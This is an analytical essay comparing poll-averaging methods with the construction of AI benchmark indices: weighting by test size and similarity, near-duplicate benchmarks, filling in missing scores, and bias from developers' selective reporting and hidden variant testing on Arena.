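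A firm could still dominate an average by polling constantly. To stop prolific firms from "flooding the zone", Silver Bulletin applies a cap based on the total number of voters a firm has contacted in a given period. It hasn't published the limit, so this example uses plusminus4's numbers. Suppose one firm publishes 20 polls of 1,000 people in the period and another publishes one. The first firm has 20,000 respondents, of which 5,000 count, so its weight is √5,000 = 70.7. The second firm's weight is √1,000 = 31.6. The first firm therefore gets 2.2 times the second firm's weight instead of 20 times, and each of its polls counts for about a ninth of the second firm's single poll.

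Decision Desk HQ, an election-results company that has averaged polls since 2018, doesn't weight polls by quality, size or age, or adjust them for house effects. It takes every public poll, fits a smooth curve through them, and publishes an average once a race has five polls. It objects that each adjustment requires a subjective choice, and that averagers sometimes make these choices without enough data to prefer one over another. It also reports that its results are in line with those of more elaborate methods. Split Ticket's 2024 average partly supports this, since it broadly agreed with those of FiveThirtyEight, The New York Times and Silver Bulletin, though all four weight their polls.

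### How many questions a test has

The sampling error of a benchmark score follows the same formula as that of a poll. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score near 70%, that is 3.2 points on 200 questions and 1.4 points on 1,000. Based on sampling error alone, the longer test should get five times the weight.

The real error is larger, because two evaluators who give the same questions to the same model also differ in prompts, harness and grading. More questions don't reduce that part of the error. The table adds a setup error to the sampling error (their squares add up) and shows how much weight the longer test then deserves:

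| Setup error | Total error, 200 questions | Total error, 1,000 questions | Weight of the longer test relative to the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 points | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 points | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 points | 10.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 |

The pollsters' square-root rule would give 2.2, which is right when the setup error is about 2 points. An error of that size is plausible for a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond. On tests of agents, where changing the harness has moved scores by more than 10 points, the number of tasks hardly matters.

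Tasks that resemble one another also give less information than unrelated ones. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from only four business scenarios, according to Artificial Analysis, and tasks in a scenario share files and context. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people in one neighbourhood, and survey statisticians have a formula for it. By that formula, if results within a scenario correlate at 0.1, the 91 tasks give as much information as about 29 unrelated ones. Repeated attempts also add less information than their number suggests. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each, but if a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the 198 attempts give no more information than 66.

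Neither of the two main indices weights benchmarks by number of tasks. In the Intelligence Index, Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%, while AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks and a weight of 5%, so each Terminal-Bench-Science task counts about 28 times as much. The ECI uses only the scores. It estimates each benchmark's noise from how far its scores fall from the fitted curve, and that scatter already includes sampling error.

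### What an evaluator could be rated on

Pollster ratings rest on elections, and an evaluator has no equivalent. Three other records might serve.

One way to rate an evaluator is by how well its scores agree with other evaluators' scores on models that both have tested. The average gap is the evaluator's house effect, which an averager can subtract, so the rating should depend on how much the gaps vary around that average. An evaluator whose gaps are 3, 3, 4 and 4 points is more useful than one whose gaps are −6, 0, 1 and 7, even though the first has a larger average gap.

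An averager could also check how well an evaluator's scores predict results that others publish later. Silver Bulletin similarly judges its settings by how well they predict new polls.

Openness about methods is the easiest record to collect. Silver Bulletin gives pollsters credit for it in its ratings, and the *Evaluation Cards* audit has already measured it for AI evaluation by counting how many of the settings needed to repeat a test each report includes.

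The lack of overlap that makes house effects hard to estimate also makes the first two records hard to compile. Rating evaluators on agreement would reward those who copy the most common harness, even if it is faulty. Pollsters are tempted to copy one another too, but an election eventually exposes a shared mistake.

For now, an evaluator's rating would have to be based mostly on openness, and it should probably change weights only a little. Justifying a spread as wide as Split Ticket's, from 100% down to 16%, would take a better record of evaluators' past performance than anyone has.

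### Near-duplicate benchmarks

In an AI index, the flooding usually comes from related benchmarks rather than from evaluators who publish many results. Epoch AI's list of benchmarks for the ECI has separate entries for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, but Epoch counts only the newer score for the two versions of FrontierMath. In Lin and Lin's collection of developers' scores, 79 of the 148 entries came from 24 families of related benchmarks. RULER, which tests how well models handle long documents, appears six times, once for each document length.

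Some benchmarks share questions. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that understand images, averages eight benchmarks, including MathVista and MMStar. MMStar took 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista. For example, one question about a timetable counts in both.

Related benchmarks can still add information. A daily pollster interviews new people every day, and a harder successor to a benchmark contains new questions. On RULER, the model Apertus-8B-Instruct scored 91.2% with the shortest documents and 61.4% with documents 16 times as long, so the entries measure different things. In a simulation by Lin and Lin, four new measurements of one ability cut the squared error of the overall estimate by 10% when the ability's total weight stayed fixed, while four exact copies didn't change it. So an index should keep related results but not give them more total weight just because there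 are many of them.

Correlation between benchmarks' scores is a poor sign of redundancy. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Mathematics and coding tests rank models almost as similarly as two coding tests do, so a rule that penalised correlation would penalise nearly every benchmark. Lin and Lin tried a standard method that derives weights from how benchmarks' scores vary together. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with benchmarks left out of the calculation, compared with 0.80 for their own method. Most of the score table was empty, which makes such calculations unreliable.

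### The weights inside the ECI

Every index has weights, even if nobody chose them. A plain average of 148 benchmarks gives RULER six times the weight of a benchmark with one entry. The ECI has no list of weights either, but Epoch AI explains that the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal, and the ECI's formulas show how much more.

If p is the expected score, a gain of one ECI point raises it by slope × p × (1 − p). The standard deviation of actual scores around p is 2 × noise level × √(p × (1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives the approximate weight of one score in a model's estimate:

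weight ≈ slope² × p × (1 − p) / (4 × noise level²).

A benchmark with twice the slope gets four times the weight, and so does one with half the noise. The weight also depends on the model, because p does. For ARC-AGI and WeirdML, whose slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, the formula gives these ratios if both benchmarks have the same noise level:

| Model's capability (ECI) | ARC-AGI's weight relative to WeirdML's |
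|---|---|
| 145 | 6.9 |
| 150 | 5.7 |
| 160 | 1.6 |
| 170 | 0.4 |

ARC-AGI dominates the estimate for a model at 145 but hardly affects it for one at 170. This is an advantage over fixed weights because a saturated test loses influence over strong models' estimates but still helps to rank weak models.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses error bars to express the same idea. In its simplified version of the ECI, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Weight is proportional to one over the error squared, so the second score would get about 1/28 of the weight of the first. This exaggerates the drop because the post assumes equal noise at every score, though it acknowledges that real scores vary less near the ends of the scale. Epoch's formula accounts for the smaller noise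 there, so the weight falls by a factor of about 5.

The fit also gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the rest. If a benchmark measures something unusual, its scores will scatter around the common curve, so the fit will estimate a high noise level for it and give it less weight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that on GeoBench, a test of understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Someone measuring general capability can treat that pattern as noise, but it matters to a buyer who needs a model for images.

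The fit does not correct for duplicate benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty is much like doubling its weight, though the split adds no data. The fit could in principle give each half less weight because it is shorter and therefore noisier, but the reduction would be small because most of the noise in the ECI doesn't come from the number of questions. For example, if a benchmark of 300 questions has a noise level of 10 points, of which sampling explains about 2.9, each half would have a noise level of about 10.4, and together the halves would get 1.85 times the weight of the original. Duplicates also make the error bars too narrow. If four equally informative scores determine a model's ECI and one of them is listed twice, the interval shrinks by about 11%.

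### Weighting by similarity

Lin and Lin designed *Balance of Benchmarks* to deal with duplicates. Their table of 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks holds 5,371 developer-reported scores and is about 90% empty. They dropped scores on which their sources disagreed by more than 5 points. Like Epoch, they fitted one S-shaped curve per benchmark to put the scores on a common scale, and they reduced the influence of scores far from the curve.

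The weights come from written descriptions of the benchmarks, without using any scores. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, places similar descriptions close together. Lin and Lin convert each distance into a similarity that is 1 for identical descriptions and falls quickly towards 0 as they diverge. Then

weight = 1 / (sum of the benchmark's similarities to every benchmark in the table, itself included).

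Suppose the invented easy benchmark appears twice in the table and the hard one once, and the two are unrelated:

| Entry | Similarity to easy (1st) | Similarity to easy (2nd) | Similarity to hard | Sum | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1st listing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Easy, 2nd listing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The two copies share the weight of one benchmark. If they were only half similar, each would have a similarity sum of 1.5 and a weight of 0.67, so the pair would count as 1.33 benchmarks. By this measure, Lin and Lin's 148 entries count as about 104 distinct ones. The six versions of RULER together count as about 2.6 average entries instead of 6.

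Duplicate benchmarks distort a model's index only if its scores imply different capabilities on different benchmarks. Model B's scores imply a capability of 2.0 on both the easy and the hard benchmark, so listing the easy one twice doesn't change its index. If a model's scores implied 1.0 on the easy benchmark and 2.0 on the hard one, listing the easy one twice would lower its index from 1.5 to 1.33 with equal weights. Similarity weights would restore it to 1.5.

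To test this on real data, Lin and Lin took eight benchmarks in turn, added four copies of each, and recalculated the ranking of all 354 configurations. A perfect method wouldn't move any model:

| Method | Average shift in rank | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 5.91 | 127 |
| Fitted curves, equal weights | 1.95 | 73 |
| Fitted curves, similarity weights | 0.63 | 44 |

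Similarity weights cut the average shift by about two-thirds. A real near-duplicate would have a differently worded description, so Lin and Lin also tested copies with reworded descriptions. The average shift then rose to 0.96, about half the average shift with equal weights. The largest shifts show that similarity weights don't fully protect against copies. A copy also slightly lowers the weights of neighbouring benchmarks, which changes the fitted curves.

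### When models report different benchmarks

In that test, every model with a score on the original also had scores on the copies. Developers rarely report results that consistently. When Lin and Lin included scores on the copies for only a quarter of those models, similarity weights did worse than equal weights, with an average shift of 0.76 compared with 0.68.

The index in effect measures models differently depending on how many of the copies they reported. Suppose an original benchmark and its four copies each get a weight of one-fifth, and two models also have a score on an unrelated benchmark with a weight of 1. The first model reported the original and all four copies, so the repeated benchmark makes up half of its total weight, as intended. The second model reported only the original, which makes up 0.2 of its total weight of 1.2, or 17%.

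Such gaps are normal in the real table. Lin and Lin paired each benchmark with the one whose description was most similar and checked what share of the models with a reported score on the first also had one on the second. The median share was 36%.

Their solution is to calculate the weights separately for each model, adding up similarities only over the benchmarks reported for that model. The second model's single score then gets its full weight of 1. With copies for a quarter of the models, the average shift fell to 0.15. The shift was smaller than with equal weights in all 88 scenarios Lin and Lin tried.

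Per-model weights also help when a second evaluator's scores are added. Artificial Analysis has run 13 of the 148 benchmarks with its own harness. When Lin and Lin added its scores for models whose developers had already reported one, the 13 benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weights, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% under per-model weights.

Pennsylvania is polled more than California. In a national estimate built from state polls, the extra polls make Pennsylvania's estimate more precise but don't give its voters more weight. An AI index should likewise combine the evaluators' scores for a benchmark first, using ratings and sample sizes, and decide separately how much the benchmark counts.

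### A few good benchmarks or many

Weighting matters less if an index builder simply chooses a few good benchmarks. Lin and Lin compared the two approaches using ten benchmarks from an old version of the Intelligence Index as the curated suite. They removed whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the same models using either the curated suite or everything that was left, and checked how well each ranking matched the removed benchmarks. These are the average rank correlations for models with at least three scores in the curated suite:

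| Method | Ten benchmarks | Full pool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.819 | 0.827 | +0.008 |
| Fitted curves, equal weights | 0.804 | 0.840 | +0.037 |
| Fitted curves, similarity weights | 0.804 | 0.839 | +0.035 |

A gain of 0.035 means, roughly, that the ranking puts 82 out of 100 pairs of models in the right order instead of 80. The gain from averaging standardised scores was too small to distinguish from zero, and with only ten benchmarks this simpler method did slightly better than the curves. A model that fits a straight line to each benchmark instead of a curve also gained 0.026 from the full pool. It reached 0.849, which is not significantly different from the result with curves and equal weights.

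Lin and Lin found the same pattern on BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks with nearly complete results for 30 configurations. Each increase in the number of tasks helped less than the one before. Going from 10 to 25 raised the correlation by 0.035, and going from 25 to 50 raised it by 0.028.

Adding benchmarks helps less when they are badly documented. Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks whose reports left it unclear which version or settings the developers had used. On the same models and the same removed benchmarks, the correlation rose from 0.743 to 0.791 for the curated suite and from 0.794 to 0.815 for the full pool. The full pool's advantage fell by about half, to 0.024, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Applying a careful admission rule to the curated suite therefore raised the correlation about as much as switching to the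 full pool did.

Similarity weights also didn't improve the predictions in the table. Their difference from equal weights was −0.002 for these models and +0.002 for a broader set, both compatible with zero. Lin and Lin connect this to a 1938 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks on combining correlated measurements. If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.73 with one another, the median that Epoch found, doubling the weight of five of them gives an index that correlates at 0.998 with the equally weighted one.

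So Decision Desk HQ's scepticism about weights is fairly well supported for AI indices on accuracy. The main reason to use weights is to protect an index from accidents and manipulation. Without them, a company could raise its models' ranking by publishing five versions of a benchmark on which those models do well.

### Rating the benchmarks

Poll averagers rate firms, and an index builder could rate benchmarks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, scored 158 benchmarks using the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They combine three measures, each between 0 and 1:

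- Discrimination is high if scores are widely spread and most pairs of models differ by more than 2% of the observed range.
- Anti-saturation is the room left for improvement, with more weight on the scores of stronger models and a small allowance for how fast scores are rising.
- Impact is the share of models that reported the benchmark, with stronger models counting more.

A statistical rule weights the three at 33%, 36% and 32%. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first with a score of 0.68. GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, scored 0.22, and ARC-Challenge, an older science test, ranked 155th with 0.16. If an index used these scores as weights, Humanity's Last Exam would count about four times as much as ARC-Challenge, which is a narrower spread than in Split Ticket's weights for pollsters.

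Two of the measures have problems as weights. Impact favors benchmarks that are popular with developers, who choose which results to report. Scores on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 have almost no room to rise (it gets 0.12 for anti-saturation), yet it ranks 16th because developers reported results on it for 61 models, and impact makes up nearly half of its total. The measure of discrimination ignores sampling error. On a test where models' scores span 15 points, it counts a gap of 0.3 points as a real difference, though with 200 questions each score would have a standard error of about 3 points. HumanEval, an old programming test, gets the maximum score for separating pairs of models, based on only four models.

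A single health score also applies equally to all models. GSM8K barely distinguishes the leading models, which nearly all get close to full marks, but it can still separate weak ones. The ECI's weights adjust for this automatically. Health scores seem more useful for deciding which benchmarks to stop running than for weighting existing results.

### Judgement, fit or similarity

| Source of the weights | Example | What earns a benchmark more weight | Main weakness |
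|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Intelligence Index | The builder considers it important | No data can show that the choice is right |
| Statistical fit | ECI | A steep curve and scores close to it | Duplicates gain weight and unusual skills lose it |
| Similarity | *Balance of Benchmarks* | Few others have a similar description | Important and trivial tests count alike |

Only judgement takes into account what the index is for. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* makes that judgement less arbitrary for professions such as law and healthcare by weighting each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. But chosen weights can change quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of the Intelligence Index to GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, and 14% to τ³-Bench Banking. The current version contains neither, and the tests removed since June made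 up 54% of the weight.

The ECI's weights don't require such decisions, but they depend on which benchmarks are in the pool. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that users could give more weight to benchmarks they find reliable or relevant, which would again require judgement.

An index builder could combine these methods by first using judgement to set how much coding, science and office work count, as the Intelligence Index does with its four categories. Similarity weights, calculated separately for each model, could then divide each category's share among its benchmarks, and the fitted curves could reduce the influence of tests that are too easy or too hard for that model. Calculating a second version with Decision Desk HQ's equal weights would show which parts of the ranking depend on these choices.

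Weighting choices matter when comparing close rivals. Lin and Lin used recent leading models' scores on eight benchmarks to predict which of two models, ranked within three places of each other, would do better on a ninth. The predictions were right 70.6% of the time with equal weights and 71.1% with similarity weights. With four benchmarks instead of eight, both methods were right 68.6% of the time.

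## Handling missing and selectively reported scores

Model A still has no score on the hard benchmark, and no choice of weights can make up for that. Real score tables have the same problem on a larger scale. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the table. How an index should treat missing scores depends on why they are missing.

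### Why the cells are empty

The simplest reason scores are missing is cost. Evaluating a model can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Even the long score lists in recent releases, such as the 43 rows for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, cover a small part of the existing benchmarks. Independent evaluators also have to choose what to test. Epoch AI tests leading models first, so its coverage of smaller models is "spottier", as it acknowledged in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

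Other scores are missing because evaluators lack access. Epoch AI can't run models that a company uses only internally, such as Google's PaLM. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that some benchmarks rely on private data or on specialists. Many benchmarks are also newer than the models in the table, and evaluators seldom go back to test old models.

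*GardenBench* (2026) notes that developers can choose to report only the benchmarks on which their models do well.

### Which gaps cause bias

If an evaluator's server fails during a test and nobody reruns it, the score is missing for a reason unrelated to how well the model would have done. If a developer runs a hard benchmark, gets an embarrassing result and leaves it out, the score is missing because it was low. Both kinds of gap occur in polling, where a firm may skip a week because of a holiday and a campaign may withhold a poll that shows it losing.

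A model from 2023 usually has no score on a benchmark from 2026. It would probably have done badly, but the score is missing because of the model's age, not because the score would have been low. The model's other scores already show that it is weak, so an index can use them to estimate the missing one.

| Why the score is missing | Plain average of the other scores | Capability from fitted curves |
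|---|---|---|
| The server failed | Noisier, but with no consistent lean | No consistent lean |
| The benchmark is newer than the model | Too high for old models, which took only the easier tests | No consistent lean, if the curves are right |
| The developer hid a low score | Too high | Too high |

### Ways to deal with a gap

After subtracting the developers' house effect of 0.4 in log-odds, the invented data set looks like this, with log-odds in brackets:

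| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.8% (1.5) | – |
| B | 88.1% (2.0) | 62.2% (0.5) |
| C | 73.1% (1.0) | 37.8% (−0.5) |

An index builder could use only the benchmarks that every model took. That leaves the easy benchmark, which ranks the models B, A, C. The method assumes that the common benchmarks are a fair sample of all of them, and it throws away a lot of data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first removed thinly tested models and benchmarks, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They then looked for complete blocks in that smaller table:

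| Benchmarks in the block | Models with a score on all of them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 |

An index that compares six models is of little use, and so is one based on four benchmarks.

The builder could instead average whatever scores each model has. This assumes that all the models took equally hard tests. It put A above B in the example at the start, and it rewards developers for skipping hard benchmarks.

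A third option is to fill each gap with the average score on that benchmark. The average of B's and C's scores on the hard benchmark is 50%, so A gets 50%. This value is sensible only because A lies exactly halfway between B and C. If C had no score on the hard benchmark either, the average would be B's score, and all three models would get 62.2%, which is 24 points more than C scored when tested. Filling with averages assumes that every untested model is typical of the tested ones, so it overestimates weak models and underestimates strong ones.

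Himmi and colleagues use ranks instead. For each benchmark, they consider every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. On the hard benchmark, B beats C, and A could be first, second or third. Treating these three rankings as equally likely gives A a one-third chance of beating B and a two-thirds chance of beating C. Each model then gets a point for each rival it beats, or a fraction of a point where the result is uncertain:

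| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Listing every possible ranking quickly becomes impossible as the number of models grows, but Himmi and colleagues derived formulas that give the same probabilities directly. The method doesn't need a common scale, and here it gives the right order. But like the previous method, it places an untested model in the middle. Suppose there were two hard benchmarks, A beat C on both, and nobody had tested B on either. A would get 1 + 2 × 1.67 = 4.33 points and B would get 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so A would rank first even though B beat it on the only test they both took.

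### The invented models, completed

The last option is to fit a model to the reported scores and use it to predict the missing ones, as with the fitted curves. In that fit, A's capability and the hard benchmark's difficulty are both 1.5, so A's predicted score on that benchmark is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 in log-odds, or 50%.

| Model | Plain average at the start | Easy, log-odds | Hard, log-odds | Average of the two |
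|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.4% | 1.5 | 0 (predicted) | 0.75 |
| B | 75.2% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| C | 66.9% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

B now ranks above A. In percentages, A's average falls from 84.4 to (81.8 + 50) / 2 = 65.9, so A goes from leading B by 9 points to trailing it by 9. Correcting the developer's score on the easy benchmark accounts for 2.6 points of the fall, and adding the missing hard benchmark accounts for the other 15.9.

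The 50% prediction assumes that the two benchmarks have equal slopes. With other plausible slopes, it ranged from 38% to 56%. A would need 68.5% to tie with B, so A ranks below B with any of these slopes. But only testing A on the hard benchmark could show whether A is unusually good at what that benchmark measures.

An index can rank models without filling in missing scores. The ECI fits its curves only to the scores that exist. Filling in predicted scores and treating them as data would understate the index's uncertainty.

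### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 84 combinations of prediction method and score scale by hiding half of a model's known scores and predicting them from the rest. The best method that could fill every gap works in log-odds and adds an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction based on two further numbers per model. The offsets correspond to capability and difficulty in the invented example. Half of the method's predictions were within 4.6 points of the real score. None of the ten most accurate combinations on either of the study's two error measures relied on simple averages.

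For 27 newly released models, predictions from five known scores had a median error of 4.8 points. The method ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly on a benchmark, ignoring differences of up to 5 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but not to rank models with similar scores.

In the complete blocks of the same data, a single factor explained between 78% and 90% of the variation among models, and two factors explained at least 91%. The main factor is general capability. The second separates long documents and coding from web research and competition mathematics, so an index with one number per model will make its largest errors on models that are much stronger in one of these pairs than in the other.

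*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the original ECI curves explained 71% of the variation in the scores they were fitted to. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they explained 81%. Predictions for a benchmark with only a handful of scores are much less trustworthy.

All these tests share a weakness because researchers can hide only scores that somebody published. If developers withhold their worst results, the tests leave out exactly those results. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tries to fill benchmark tables with a general-purpose model, points out that real gaps have no known true value to check against.

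### When developers publish only their best results

Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the five on which its model did best relative to the scores that the model's capability predicts. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Assume that the residuals follow a bell curve with a mean of zero.

The five highest of ten draws from a bell curve are on average 0.74 standard deviations above the mean. So if a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the five scores with the highest residuals, those scores overstate the model's capability by 0.74 times the standard deviation of the residuals. If that standard deviation is 0.3 in log-odds, the bias is 0.22, and a model that should score 50% looks like one that should score 55.5%.

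The value of 0.3 is a guess, and it may be too low. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of how fast AI prices are falling, fitted similar curves to 4,605 real scores and found a standard deviation of 0.449. Part of that comes from differences between evaluators, so it is probably too high for results from a single developer. This table gives the bias under both values:

| Benchmarks published out of ten | Bias in standard deviations | Bias near 50%, if the standard deviation is 0.3 | If it is 0.449 |
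|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 8 | 0.32 | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 0.74 | 5.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 3 | 1.07 | 7.9 points | 11.7 points |
| 1 | 1.54 | 11.3 points | 16.6 points |

This bias is hard to detect because every published score may be accurate. An independent evaluator who reran the five published benchmarks would get the same results and find no house effect. The usual test, predicting one published score from the other four, wouldn't reveal the bias either. The prediction would be about right because the same selection inflated all five. The bias would show in the five unpublished scores, which are on average 0.22 below what the model's true capability predicts. The fit's estimate of that capability is 0.22 too high, so the fit would overestimate the unpublished scores by 0.44, or about 11 points near 50%.

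The same could be true of Model A. If its developer had run the hard benchmark, got 40% and not published the score, the prediction of 50% would be 10 points too high, and nothing in the table would show the error.

Campaigns do something similar with their internal polls, which they can publish or keep private. According to Split Ticket, Nate Silver found in 2017 that released internal and partisan polls were off by four or five points on average, in favour of the sponsor's party. Silver Bulletin starts by assuming a smaller bias in partisan polls. These figures don't separate the effect of selective release from that of slanted methods, and a poll averager doesn't need to, because the election result shows their combined effect.

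An AI averager has to measure a developer's house effect separately from the effect of selective reporting. It can estimate the house effect by comparing the developer's published scores with independent scores on the same benchmarks. To estimate the effect of selection, it needs independent results on benchmarks that the developer could have reported but didn't. If models consistently do worse than predicted on those benchmarks, the size of the shortfall shows how much selection there was. This is a good reason for independent testers to run the benchmarks missing from a release instead of checking the ones it contains.

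Including independent scores also reduces the bias. If a model has five selected scores and five independent ones with equal weight, the bias of 0.22 falls to 0.11. The bias is largest in the first days after a release, when the developer's scores may be the only ones available.

### Private testing on Arena

Developers can also select among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), the best-known study of this, combined several sources covering 2 million contests on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, with 243 models from 42 developers. Some of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

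"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a few developers were testing many unreleased variants on Arena under anonymous names, with no obligation to publish the results. The paper identifies 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. It identifies none from academic laboratories.

The size of this benefit is less clear. In the study's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. In the researchers' experiment on Arena, four other models ranked between two identical copies of the same model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. For comparison, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) reported in *Polyrating* that only 50 points separated the first and tenth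 models on Arena at the time.

LMArena replied that the simulated gain had nothing to do with Arena's data, because its size came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good.

Both sides are partly right, because the gain comes partly from luck and partly from real differences between variants. The ratings of the two identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. If those were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points by chance. New votes after release remove the gain from luck. The gain from real differences is legitimate if the developer releases the winning variant, but choosing variants this way still favours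 models that suit Arena's voters over models that are better in general.

LMArena offered at the time to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026 version), goes further and treats any score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and won't stop a test of a public model once it has begun. But developers may still test several variants before release and receive the results privately. Arena has not adopted the study's main recommendations, which were to publish every result and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

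Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead statistically unconvincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies make the same mistakes and so offer fewer chances of a high score by luck. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent attempts.

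Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads by one model over the next, 391 were too small to be convincing even without hidden testing. The top model's lead was convincing with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how similar they were, but not with 27 under the study's main assumptions. On the newer version of the leaderboard, one lead stayed convincing in every check with 27 hidden variants. Xu and colleagues' correction for luck can't account for hidden variants, because it uses only the models that appear on the leaderboard.

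### Testing the ECI's defence

Epoch AI's defence against cherry-picking is that its own tests and independent leaderboards report results regardless of outcome. The list of benchmarks makes it possible to check this. Epoch AI takes developer-reported scores for these 14:

- general knowledge and science: MMLU, ARC AI2, OpenBookQA, ScienceQA and TriviaQA
- common sense and language: HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, LAMBADA, Adversarial NLI and SuperGLUE
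- reasoning and mathematics: BBH and GSM8K
- cybersecurity: Cybench

All of these except Cybench are older, saturated tests with little influence on a strong model's ECI, so a developer would gain little by choosing which of them to report. The defence holds up well for rankings of current models.

Selective reporting could bias comparisons over time. Zhu's separate fit with 64 benchmarks used scores from Epoch's public database. Developers had reported 26% of the scores overall, but 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and the source of another 17% was unknown. If developers in 2023 chose their benchmarks more selectively than evaluators do now, the estimates of older models' capabilities would be too high, and progress since then would look slower than it was.

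Epoch AI relies on the maintainers of outside leaderboards to verify "submitted results". Even an independent leaderboard may omit poor results if it accepts submissions, because developers can decide not to submit. An index builder should therefore record who decided to run each test as well as who ran it. Leaderboards whose maintainers choose the models themselves give much better protection against selective reporting.

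### Models with only a few scores

One way to handle models with too few scores is to drop them, as the ECI does with models that have fewer than four. The alternative is to include them and allow for the uncertainty. Zhu's price study estimated a capability for each of 782 models, with standard errors ranging from 0.033 to 3.337 (median 0.135).

One of Zhu's methods pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average of the models that first went on sale in the same month:

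adjusted capability = group average + share kept × (estimate − group average),

share kept = V / (V + standard error²),

where V is the variance of true capability among models of the same age, which Zhu estimates at 0.275. This is the same kind of shrinkage that pollsters apply to house effects. For a model with an estimate of 2.0 in a group that averages 1.0, it gives:

| Standard error | Share kept | Adjusted capability |
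|---|---|---|
| 0.033 (smallest) | 99.6% | 2.00 |
| 0.135 (median) | 94% | 1.94 |
| 1.0 | 22% | 1.22 |
| 3.337 (largest) | 2% | 1.02 |

When a model has few reported scores, its release date helps in estimating its ability, since newer models are usually better. But a real breakthrough will look ordinary until more results arrive.

Zhu's main method carries the uncertainty through to the price index instead. It draws 20 plausible capabilities for each model, calculates the whole index once for each set of draws, and combines the results. Suppose one model's capability is 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0 and another's is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1. A ranking based on the estimates alone puts the more uncertain model first. That model would come first in only about 69% of repeated draws, or roughly 14 of 20, and this share could be reported with the index.

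Zhu's results depended heavily on the method. At constant quality, prices fell by about 40% a year with repeated draws, 53% with shrinkage, and 59% when the estimates were treated as exact. Zhu doesn't claim to know which is right. The draws probably understate the fall because they used only benchmark scores, so they contain random scatter unrelated to price, which makes price look less closely related to capability than it is. The same problem is likely to arise when other researchers compare an index's published draws with cost or computing power.

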